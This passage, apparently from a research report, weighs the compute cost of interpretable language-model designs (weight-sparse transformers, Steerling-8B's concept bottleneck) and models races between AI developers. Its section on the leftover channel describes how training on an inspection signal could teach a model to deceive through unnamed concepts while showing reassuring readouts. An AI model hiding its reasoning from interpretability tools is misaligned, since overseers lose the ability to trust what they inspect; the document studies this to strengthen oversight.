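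where M is the width and K is the number of active neurons. To hold L constant while K falls, M has to grow as K shrinks to the power 0.4. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore requires about 2.3 times the width. The neurons also became much easier to describe. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell which passages activated it 87% of the time, against 61% for a dense model with the same loss.

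The figure of 2.3 compares two sparse models, but a comparison with a dense model is more relevant here. The main sparse model needed feedforward layers eight times as wide as the dense model it matched, which suggests a G of up to about 8. That would still be a large improvement on 100, but these models had only five layers and a very simple subject. They are also less transparent than OpenAI's, because each neuron still connects to every channel it could read from. A person can label the neurons but can't trace a computation by following a handful of weights.

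Commercial work on faster models may reduce the hardware penalty for this kind of sparsity. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, a 2026 project by Sakana AI with NVIDIA, reports that over 95% of the neurons in the feedforward layers of modern language models are inactive for any given word. The project released GPU software that exploits this to speed up training and use. Inactive neurons differ from zero weights, so the gains may not carry over to OpenAI's method. Developers who need only readable concepts can use designs such as Steerling-8B, which require less compute.

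### How far behind a sparse model would be

If weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times the compute (G), they lag by 14 to 21 months at the central estimate of growth in effective compute, or by two to three years if effective compute grows only tenfold a year.

The AI evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or almost exactly tenfold a year. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best public models had a time horizon of 27 hours. The table shows the time horizon of a developer that lags behind them, assuming the trend had held throughout.

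| Growth of effective compute | G | Lag | Time horizon when the frontier is at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times a year | 100 | 14 months | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 50 times a year | 1,000 | 21 months | 27 minutes |
| 10 times a year | 100 | 24 months | 16 minutes |
| 10 times a year | 1,000 | 36 months | under 2 minutes |

These figures probably overstate the lag somewhat. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, 20 months earlier, which is twice what the second row implies. Still, a company selling software agents could hardly survive if it alone accepted a lag of this size, because its rivals' agents would complete in one go tasks that its own could manage only in small pieces. Its customers would also pay for the extra compute with every answer, and the surcharge would far exceed the 10% that already worried Leike. If all companies accepted the sacrifice together,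 each would be just as tempted to defect, though a leap of one or two years might be hard to hide from inspectors.

Applying the range to frontier models is a long extrapolation, because it comes from models that could complete lines of Python but would fail at nearly everything METR tests. If the ratio grows with scale, as it did for LSTMs, the true lag would be longer. Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever use the method to train a frontier model directly.

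### How much of a sparse model people can read

The extra compute would be easier to justify if it produced a model that people understood completely, but so far it hasn't. The team explained three circuits by hand, picking tasks that looked simple and spending about a day of a researcher's work on each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Leo Gao, the lead researcher, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that randomly chosen neurons are generally much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

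Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim measured this for single weights in July 2026, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it didn't. The first had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and the second no more than 25%. They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text.

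According to the paper's summary, 12 to 31% of the weights have a single short description of this kind. The detailed results vary with the strictness of the test:

| Model | Passed on fresh text | Passed reliably across ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse story model | 17% | 10% |
| Dense story model | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5% | 0.4% |

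Sparse training makes weights easier to describe, and the advantage over dense models grows as the test becomes stricter. But between 65% and 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no description that passes. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the method can't express, since its rules use only the tokens near a given position. The descriptions that pass specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. The pass rate also changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules. An agreement requiring developers to explain a minimum share of a model's parts would therefore also have to specify the tool they use.

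A more worrying weakness is that pruning can find a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn. Drori repeated the main experiment on English stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, in which the right word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. In other circuits, some nodes had a different role after pruning than in the full model.

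Drori also ran the pruning algorithm 100 times on a task with two people in each sentence, always of opposite sex. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people were of the same sex, yet the full model gave the right answer a probability of 81% there. An inspector who relied on one of these circuits would have badly misjudged the model. As Drori says, the pruning is at fault, and the result doesn't show that sparse training is a mistake. Drori's version also set the deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which may have made the failures worse. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail the strictest tests of faithfulness.

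Some concepts also remain spread across several nodes that have other functions, especially in the harder tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in reply to Gao and colleagues how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which must involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous even on optimistic assumptions and that people might need AI systems to understand them. Capable models may also do complicated things in ways that have no simple description.

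### The value of a readable model far behind the frontier

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train new models a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. The main hope is to scale the method up to a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to learn from it how such systems work in general. Gao never saw the method mainly as a way to build products.

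Training a sparse equivalent of GPT-3 would be expensive but possible for a large company. GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train, so 100 to 1,000 times as much would be 3×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁶ FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Improvements in algorithms since 2020 should reduce the compute needed. The greater obstacle is that nobody has kept a sparse model interpretable at close to that size.

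Findings from such a model would have to carry over to opaque ones, and some early evidence suggests they might. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models, and both kinds have trouble predicting the same tokens. The team also trained small sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When the researchers changed how a sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other type. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged model for a narrow but important subject such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a frontier model does.

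Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing at each step instead of guessing from its printed output. A safety method that people understand this well is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails. A commenter on Gao's essay thinks full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Even answering one question reliably requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. This objection is strong against a complete account of GPT-3, but much weaker against using a sparse model to learn what to look for in a dense one.

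This plan is attractive because it needs very little coordination. One company or government could fund a readable research model while continuing to deploy opaque ones. It would spend some money but lose no customers, and its rivals wouldn't have to agree. However, the systems people use would stay opaque until the research succeeded.

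## Steerling-8B: a small cost for partial interpretability

A developer can make a deployable model partly interpretable while sacrificing far less capability, by making only its last step readable and leaving the rest of the network opaque. Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights released in February 2026. In the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the readable step reduces capability by a small, fixed amount however large the model grows. If they are right, developers could adopt concept-level interpretability with almost no capability sacrifice.

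### How the model splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model with two extra channels. A standard transformer with 32 layers turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. In an ordinary model this list, h, goes straight to the output stage, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling-8B first splits it into three lists of the same length:

h = k + u + r

Here k comes from named concepts, u comes from concepts that the model learned without names, and r is whatever is left over.

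To produce k, a small network gives each named concept an activation between 0 and 1, according to how strongly the concept applies at that point in the text. Each concept has a list of 4,096 numbers, learned in training and the same for every text. The program multiplies each concept's list by its activation and adds up the results. It computes u the same way from the unnamed concepts. The sums include only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones, so a person has at most 160 to examine at each point.

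The output stage only multiplies and adds, so a token's score is the sum of the scores that the three parts would produce separately. To take an invented example, if "paperback" scores 7, the exact breakdown might be 3 points from a concept called "academic and commercial publishing", 1 from other named concepts, 2 from unnamed ones and 1 from the leftover.

Guide Labs set the concept names before training. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and the language model named each cluster. After merging duplicates and adding some categories of its own, the company had 33,732 labels. A smaller model then applied them to each passage in the training corpus, and Steerling-8B learned to predict the labels along with the text. Further penalties pushed 101,196 unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones missed. Guide Labs'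 *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some of the resulting concepts, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters.

The model also fills in hidden words in blocks of 64 tokens, whereas most language models write strictly from left to right. Because it has learned to handle hidden words, people can use them as a sensible baseline for estimating how much each word of a prompt mattered. Users can also look up training passages that resemble an answer, though Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those passages caused the answer.

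### What stays opaque

The breakdown shows which concepts raised a token's score, but not how the 32 layers produced those concepts. Madsen and colleagues "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The concept module holds about 4% of the weights in Steerling-8B and would hold under 1% in a frontier model. The overhead therefore shrinks with scale, as they argue, but the share of weights outside the readable step would grow from about 96% to more than 99%.

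The named concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. About 33,600 of the labels are for content, 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups, and only 8 for matters relevant to alignment. The concepts can help a user find out why a chatbot brought up publishing, or make it stop. But users have very few concepts to check if they want to know whether the model is planning to deceive them, and that planning could happen entirely inside the layers.

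### The scaling experiment

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: left-to-right models and fill-in (diffusion) models, each with and without the concept module. They set four compute budgets for each family. Within a budget they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text, and fitted a curve to find the lowest loss the budget could buy. They then fitted a power law to the four lowest losses,

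L = a × C^α,

where C is compute. The more negative the exponent α, the faster loss falls. A separate fit estimated the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

| Family | Compute budgets (FLOP) | Exponent α | Loss floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3×10²⁰ | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
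| Diffusion | 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3×10²⁰ | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues treat the difference in exponents as an artefact and conclude that interpretability imposes a fixed offset. Taken literally, the exponents imply that loss falls faster with the concept module, so a large enough interpretable model would overtake its opaque counterpart. But they point out that the concept library is the same size in every model. At the smallest size, with about 10 million weights in the transformer, the module makes up 89% of all the weights. By their formula, it nearly triples the compute per token there, but adds only about 3.5% in Steerling-8B. The proportionally larger overhead in small models makes the line look steeper than it is.

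The explanation is plausible, but it weakens the conclusion. If a shrinking burden distorts the slope, the experiment can't show what the slope would be without it, and the distortion could hide a real penalty that grows slowly with scale. The fitted floors don't help, because their intervals are very wide and both interpretable families have lower floors than their opaque counterparts, which is hard to believe of a design that mainly adds constraints.

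The range of training compute is also narrow. Madsen and colleagues describe it as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets for models with concepts span a factor of only 31. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 1.6 million times the largest of these budgets. Steerling-8B, at 7.6×10²² FLOP, extends the range considerably. Its loss was 2.72. From the small models, the fit that includes a floor predicted 2.61 and the simple power law predicted 2.25, so the steep slope did flatten out, as one would expect of an artefact. But the paper compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models and not with a matching model without concepts, so this result shows only that its loss was roughly predictable, not how much the concepts raised it.

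### From loss to compute

A small difference in loss can hide a large difference in compute. If loss follows a power law with an exponent of −0.06, a model whose loss is x times as high needs

G = x^(1/0.06)

times the compute to catch up. For a loss 3% higher, G is 1.03 to the power 16.7, or about 1.6. The lags below use the same two growth rates of effective compute as before.

| Loss higher by | G | Lag if effective compute grows 50-fold a year | Lag if it grows 10-fold |
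|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.6 | 6 weeks | 2.5 months |
| 5% | 2.25 | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 4.9 | 5 months | 8 months |

With the steeper exponent of −0.070, the first two values of G would be about 1.5 and 2.0.

The percentages are only illustrations, but they show how precise a claim of a "small" capability sacrifice has to be. Steerling-8B's actual loss was about 4% above the prediction, a gap equivalent to roughly a factor of two in compute. That error is as large as the sacrifice one would want to detect.

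Madsen and colleagues also use "offset" ambiguously, sometimes for the exponents and sometimes for the loss. If the exponents differ, G changes with scale. If they are equal and the interpretable model's loss is always, say, 3% higher, G stays at 1.6. If the loss is instead higher by a constant amount, that gap becomes a larger percentage as losses fall, so the compute penalty G grows.

### Benchmark scores against other small models

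On seven tests of common sense, knowledge and mathematics, Steerling-8B averages 51.6%. The paper compares it with six open models of similar size, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The six models score between 48.2% (Llama 2 7B) and 67.3% (OLMo 2 7B), and average 57.8%. Steerling-8B is about 11% below that average, which Madsen and colleagues round to 10%.

Steerling-8B beats two of the six models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics on which it scores 44.4% against their 13.1% and 17.4%. Without that test, it trails both by one or two points. Guide Labs added mathematical material late in training, which raised the GSM8K score from 14.0%, so the lead probably reflects the choice of data and is weak evidence about the architecture.

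The gap is wider for the version trained to follow instructions, which is the kind of language model most people use. On a different set of six tests, that version averages 33.6%, while five comparable models average 45.4%.

Comparisons like these reflect differences in data, compute and training method as well as any capability lost by using the concepts, but they are still good evidence against a very large loss. If G were 100, Steerling-8B would perform like an opaque model trained on less than 10²¹ FLOP. A model trained with so little compute would be unlikely to come so close to Llama 2 7B, even with better data. A G between 1 and 10 would fit all of this evidence, but the evidence doesn't establish the value.

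Guide Labs has a commercial interest in a low figure. It sells Clarity, which it presents as the first inherently interpretable platform and which runs on the instruction-following version of Steerling-8B. The company had also committed itself to the idea before publishing the full analysis, when it called interpretability "a fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. In its favour, it released the models, so outsiders can repeat some of the measurements, and the technical report describes several problems. For instance, the schedule for hiding words became too aggressive halfway through training and damaged the model's general knowledge, which later training had to restore.

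### The leftover channel

The drop in capability is small only if the model keeps the leftover. In a smaller test, with a model of 1.5 billion weights, Madsen and colleagues removed the leftover and forced everything through the named and unnamed concepts. The loss was higher from the start and never recovered. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The team kept the leftover because they were unsure how the damage would compound in larger models. How much capability a large model would lose without it is therefore unknown.

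The leftover also makes the bottleneck much weaker. It is by definition h minus the two concept parts, so the three parts always add up to the same h that an ordinary model would have sent to the output stage. If the module wrongly detects "gardening" in a sentence about tax, the leftover contains the gardening numbers with the opposite sign, the two cancel, and the output is unchanged. The sum would be just as exact with a useless set of concepts, so the breakdown is informative only if the leftover is small.

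Guide Labs encourages this by randomly dropping some of the leftover during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. It then measures how much of each token's score comes through the concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. The share was 85% at the end of the main training run, 88% after the next stage and 89% in the instruction-following version. This is encouraging, but the figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it would be just as high if most of it came from the unnamed ones. An unnamed concept is not much easier to interpret than a neuron, because somebody has to work out afterwards what it responds to.

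The designers traded some readability for lower overhead by storing the unnamed concepts in a compressed form. This made that part of the module about 15 times smaller, but in the small-scale test it also lowered the share passing through the concepts from about 90% to 80%.

### Whether the names describe what drives the output

In a LessWrong discussion also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic objected that Guide Labs had used "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signal that people will later use to inspect it. This can teach the model to produce a reassuring signal while something else determines its behaviour. The critic thought the labelled concepts might have no causal effect on the model's decisions.

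Madsen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by treating the accuracy of the numbers and the accuracy of the concept names as separate questions. If somebody removes one concept's contribution and holds the other parts fixed, a token's score changes by exactly the amount in the breakdown. In that sense the concepts do have a causal effect, though only on the last step. But a concept's name may not describe everything the concept does. A concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, and the breakdown would still correctly predict the effect of removing it. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage, and their method discourages it without ruling it out.

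The team's main defence is to feed the output stage the correct labels instead of the model's own activations for part of the training. This gives the model less opportunity to pass extra information through a named concept. A small-scale test suggests the precaution matters. When the team phased out the correct labels completely, capability was unaffected, but the match between concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the team kept using the labels half the time.

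To get these scores, the team lists the words that each concept promotes most, and a language model rates how well they fit the concept's name. Steerling-8B scores about 3.8, close to the level at which most of the words fit. The same language model also named the clusters, so it may score the fit higher than a person would.

Guide Labs showed annotators the words most typical of 100 concepts in the training text. The annotators called the words a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, other annotators rated the machine-written names at 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people at 3.50, without knowing which were which. Decoys scored under 3. This is decent evidence that the library makes sense to people, but the annotators were judging words from the training text, not what the concepts do inside Steerling-8B.

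Steering comes closer to testing that. The team steered the model towards a concept by adding that concept's numbers to its internal state, and a language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2. The concept's presence rose from 0.03 to 1.07, compared with 0.91 when the team asked for the concept in a prompt. The quality of the writing was much worse than with a prompt, and about a third of the concepts, among the less common ones, never became active at any steering strength. Training the model to respond to steering raised the scores to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. These results show that many concepts can influence the text when steering amplifies them, but they are weaker evidence that the concepts explain what the model writes without steering.

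Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that all the company's interpretability measures improve with training compute. Larger models are better at detecting the right concepts and keeping named and unnamed ones separate, and models trained on more text have concepts that fit their names better. But the improvement may not last through further training. Teaching Steerling-8B to follow instructions raised the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts from 1.5 to 2.9, where lower is better.

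The critic's worry seems overstated for the current model. Its labels describe a text's subject, such as tax, and nothing in the training rewards the model for hiding that subject. This would change if developers began rewarding or punishing a model for the concepts it uses, which Madsen and colleagues suggest as a next step. A model punished whenever a "deception" concept is active could learn to deceive through the unnamed concepts or the leftover, which would make the readable part misleading.

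### Why the two cost estimates are compatible

The sparse-model team's estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the compute can be right even if Steerling-8B needs less than 10 times, because the two designs provide different degrees of interpretability. A weight-sparse transformer restricts every layer, while Steerling-8B leaves its 32 layers dense, so they run efficiently on ordinary chips, and adds a fairly small module at the end.

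The sparse model costs more, but when it closes a Python string, a person can trace the whole route from the opening quote to the prediction. In Steerling-8B, a person might see that a concept for text strings raised the score of the double quote, but couldn't see how the layers stored which kind of quote had opened the string.

The two projects also report different effects of scale. More training text made the sparse models' circuits larger, while it made Steerling-8B's concepts fit their names better. These results are compatible because circuit size reflects how complicated the computation is, while Guide Labs measures only how well the model's last step matches a list of names. Both can increase in the same model. For the same reason, the fact that the bottleneck reduces capability only slightly isn't evidence that full interpretability will come to require only a small sacrifice.

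If an agreement between developers required only an "interpretable design", every developer would choose the qualifying grade that sacrificed the least capability. A G of about 2 would set a company back by around two months at the central growth rate, and some companies might accept that without any agreement. To get more than a labelled last step, the parties would have to specify how much of the output may come from unnamed concepts and the leftover, and find a way to check it. Each percentage point they cut from those channels could increase the sacrifice, and the only evidence so far of how steeply it would rise is the small test without the leftover.

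## Race models: why giving up capability alone may not last

A developer that gives up capability alone faces the same choice again each time a rival releases a better system. OpenAI's competitors face it now that Astra has a more efficient but less legible design. The argument that a careful developer will sooner or later give in has four premises:

1. Capability decides who wins, whether the contest is for customers or for military power.
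2. Winning is worth much more than coming second.
3. Everyone shares the danger. If one developer's system causes a catastrophe, the careful developers suffer too.
4. No developer can see what its rivals are doing or bind them to a promise.

If all four hold, a developer that gives up capability alone sacrifices a lot for little safety. It loses the prize, remains exposed to its rivals' systems and can't make its restraint conditional on theirs. It either drops the interpretable design or falls so far behind that its design stops mattering. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument about states in 2024. He thought an arms-control treaty would be unstable because a state that fell months behind might stay behind permanently, so each state would be too tempted to break out of it first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, quotes and disputes this passage.

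### Objections to the premises

A less capable system doesn't always lose. Abraham, Kavner and Moon point out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, that a laggard can benefit from the leader's work, and that a rushed system may cause small accidents that turn the public against its maker. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work.) Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a laggard can steal the leader's weights or train its own model on the leader's outputs. These shortcuts are less useful to a developer committed to interpretable designs. It can copy a rival's data and training methods, but deploying a stolen opaque model would break the commitment.

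Coming second may also be less harmful than the argument assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could automatically dominate the others. If progress comes in many small steps, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15 to dominate them. The lag of about two months at a G of 2 would then matter far less than the 14 to 21 months estimated for weight-sparse transformers. The usual reply is that AI systems may soon speed up AI research so much that a two-month lead becomes decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that progress this fast would make it more likely that nobody controls the result. That is a good reason to value winning less, but it doesn't show that the lead would stay small.

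Shared danger makes it harder to keep giving up capability alone, but only up to a point. A developer that switches to an opaque design keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the added harm, so it is tempted to switch. But if the harm is great enough, even that part gives it a selfish reason not to. Some consequences also fall on the developer alone. When an opaque product injures its users, its maker faces the lawsuits and may lose customers to a more careful rival.

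Developers interact repeatedly, so each can promise to hold back as long as the other does and threaten to race forever if the other defects. Abraham and colleagues adapt this idea to a race that ends once somebody builds AGI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the threat works as long as both sides do better per round under steady development than under mutual acceleration. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish a breach, so the threat weakens just when the temptation to defect is strongest. The threat also works only if each side can detect a breach. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development doesn't meet the conditions for repetition to sustain cooperation, which include patient players and observable actions. Patience is hard to change, but inspections can make actions easier to observe.

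### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

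The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A large capability gap between designs is like a small µ, because the choice of design then matters more than most other differences between the teams.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The two balance when

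s = µ/(en),

and if this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, because a strong team will probably win without taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it sets its safety level s to Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. This is just low enough that the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it.

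The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when µ = 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps in the race as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

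Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because with many teams the winner is unlikely to be a weak one taking risks. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that splitting the same limited resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. They also find that in a large enough market, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

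Enmity is a slightly misleading name, because e also depends on how bad the disaster is. It equals the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 100, losing 10 and a disaster −800, then e is 90/900, or 0.1, even if the teams hate each other. In this model, fear of a terrible disaster makes teams more careful.

The most surprising result is that teams are safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In the model, no team can observe another's safety level or make a promise that depends on it. The model therefore doesn't test an agreement with inspectors, and this result isn't evidence against inspections. It does suggest that inspectors should confirm which design a developer uses while revealing as little as possible about how well its system performs.

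### A worked game between two designs

An invented game with two developers shows when a joint sacrifice could last. They share a prize of 100, and each chooses an interpretable or an opaque design. If they choose the same design, each expects 50. Otherwise, the developer with the opaque design gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of disaster is 5% if both designs are interpretable, 20% if one is opaque and 30% if both are. In a disaster, neither developer gets any of the prize, and each loses a further D.

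When both choose interpretable designs, each has a 95% chance of getting 50 and a 5% chance of losing D, for an expected payoff of 47.5 − 0.05D. The same method gives the other rows.

| One developer's choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | D = 100 | D = 200 | D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | Interpretable | 47.5 − 0.05D | 42.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Opaque | Interpretable | 72 − 0.2D | 52 | 32 | 12 |
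| Interpretable | Opaque | 8 − 0.2D | −12 | −32 | −52 |
| Opaque | Opaque | 35 − 0.3D | 5 | −25 | −55 |

Against an interpretable rival, going opaque is the better choice if 72 − 0.2D is more than 47.5 − 0.05D, which is true when D is below 24.5/0.15, or about 163. Against an opaque rival, it is the better choice if 35 − 0.3D is more than 8 − 0.2D, which is true when D is below 27/0.1, or 270.

Below 163, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers choose the opaque design, although each would prefer that both chose the interpretable one. Between 163 and 270, it is an assurance game, in which each developer does best by matching the other. Above 270, a developer does better with the interpretable design even if the other chooses the opaque one, so no agreement is necessary.

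In the middle range, whether a developer should hold back depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. When D is 200, a developer gains 5.5 points by matching a restrained rival but loses 7 by holding back against an opaque one. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the developer is at least 56% sure that its rival is holding back too. The required confidence is 91% when D is 170 but only 13% when D is 250. Developers need better verification when the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

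Developers may also disagree about D. If one estimates it at 100 and the other at 200, the first will choose an opaque design whatever the other does. The second would have stayed interpretable if the first did, but if it knows the first's estimate, it will choose an opaque design too. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help an agreement as much as inspections could.

A smaller capability gap lowers both thresholds because the opaque developer takes less of the prize. If that developer's share is w, the first threshold is (0.8w − 47.5)/0.15 and the second is (0.8w − 45)/0.1.

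| Split when designs differ | Prisoner's dilemma below | Interpretable design pays alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 163 | 270 |
| 80 to 20 | 110 | 190 |
| 70 to 30 | 57 | 110 |
| 60 to 40 | 3 | 30 |

The prisoner's dilemma almost disappears when the split is 60/40. With D at 100, both developers go opaque under a 90/10 split, but neither does under a 60/40 split, even without an agreement.

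The table assumes that the design is equally safe in every row, which is unlikely, since designs that give up less capability, such as Steerling-8B, leave more of the network unreadable. Suppose such a design reduces the risk of disaster by only half as much, so that the chances of disaster are 17.5%, 25% and 30%. With a split of 60 to 40, the thresholds are then 50 and 100, which are higher than for a fully safe design with the same split but much lower than 163 and 270. On these numbers, developers would find it easier to keep an agreement on a moderately safe design with a small capability gap than on a very safe one with a large gap, although the first agreement would leave a higher risk of disaster if both held.

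The game also changes if one careful developer is enough to prevent most disasters. Suppose the risk with one opaque design is 10% instead of 20%, with the original split of 90 to 10. For any D between 130 and 670, each developer then prefers to go opaque if its rival is restrained, and to be restrained if its rival is opaque. Each would try to get the other to make the sacrifice. Game theorists call this chicken, and trust alone doesn't solve it. The developers would have to agree on who holds back, or share the prize so that both are willing to hold back.

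### An experiment on an idealised race

People don't necessarily behave as these models predict, and few studies have tested the predictions directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, matched them in pairs and analysed the choices of 338. Each pair acted as two companies in a technological race.

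In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5. Each player also earned 1 point per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. From round 5 on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

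Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Each person's appetite for gambling, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices in the race.

The payoffs suggest that a higher maximum risk changed so little because choosing Unsafe occasionally remained attractive even when always choosing it would leave both players much worse off. In an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect 27 each at a maximum risk of 60% and 7 at 90%. But a player whose opponent always chose Safe could win outright by choosing Unsafe once, at a risk of 7% or 10%, respectively.

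After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen it. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind also appeared to raise their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

The paper's title is based on this second pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.11) when the researchers didn't account for each player's first move. Among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again, which is the opposite pattern. The evidence for copying is much stronger, although the researchers caution that neither pattern proves cause and effect.

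The experiment is a reasonable test of how people respond to a prize for speed, but a poor test of how they respond to shared danger, since a setback hurt only the winner. The copying is still relevant to an agreement on designs, because restraint can spread the same way. Players were more likely to play Safe if their rival had just done so.

### Whether a state gains by racing

Researchers who model the race between the United States and China disagree about whether a severe enough danger would stop it. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), it wouldn't. Either of two states can deploy AGI first, at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe and creates value V, of which the second state gets a share S and the first gets the rest. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

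- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
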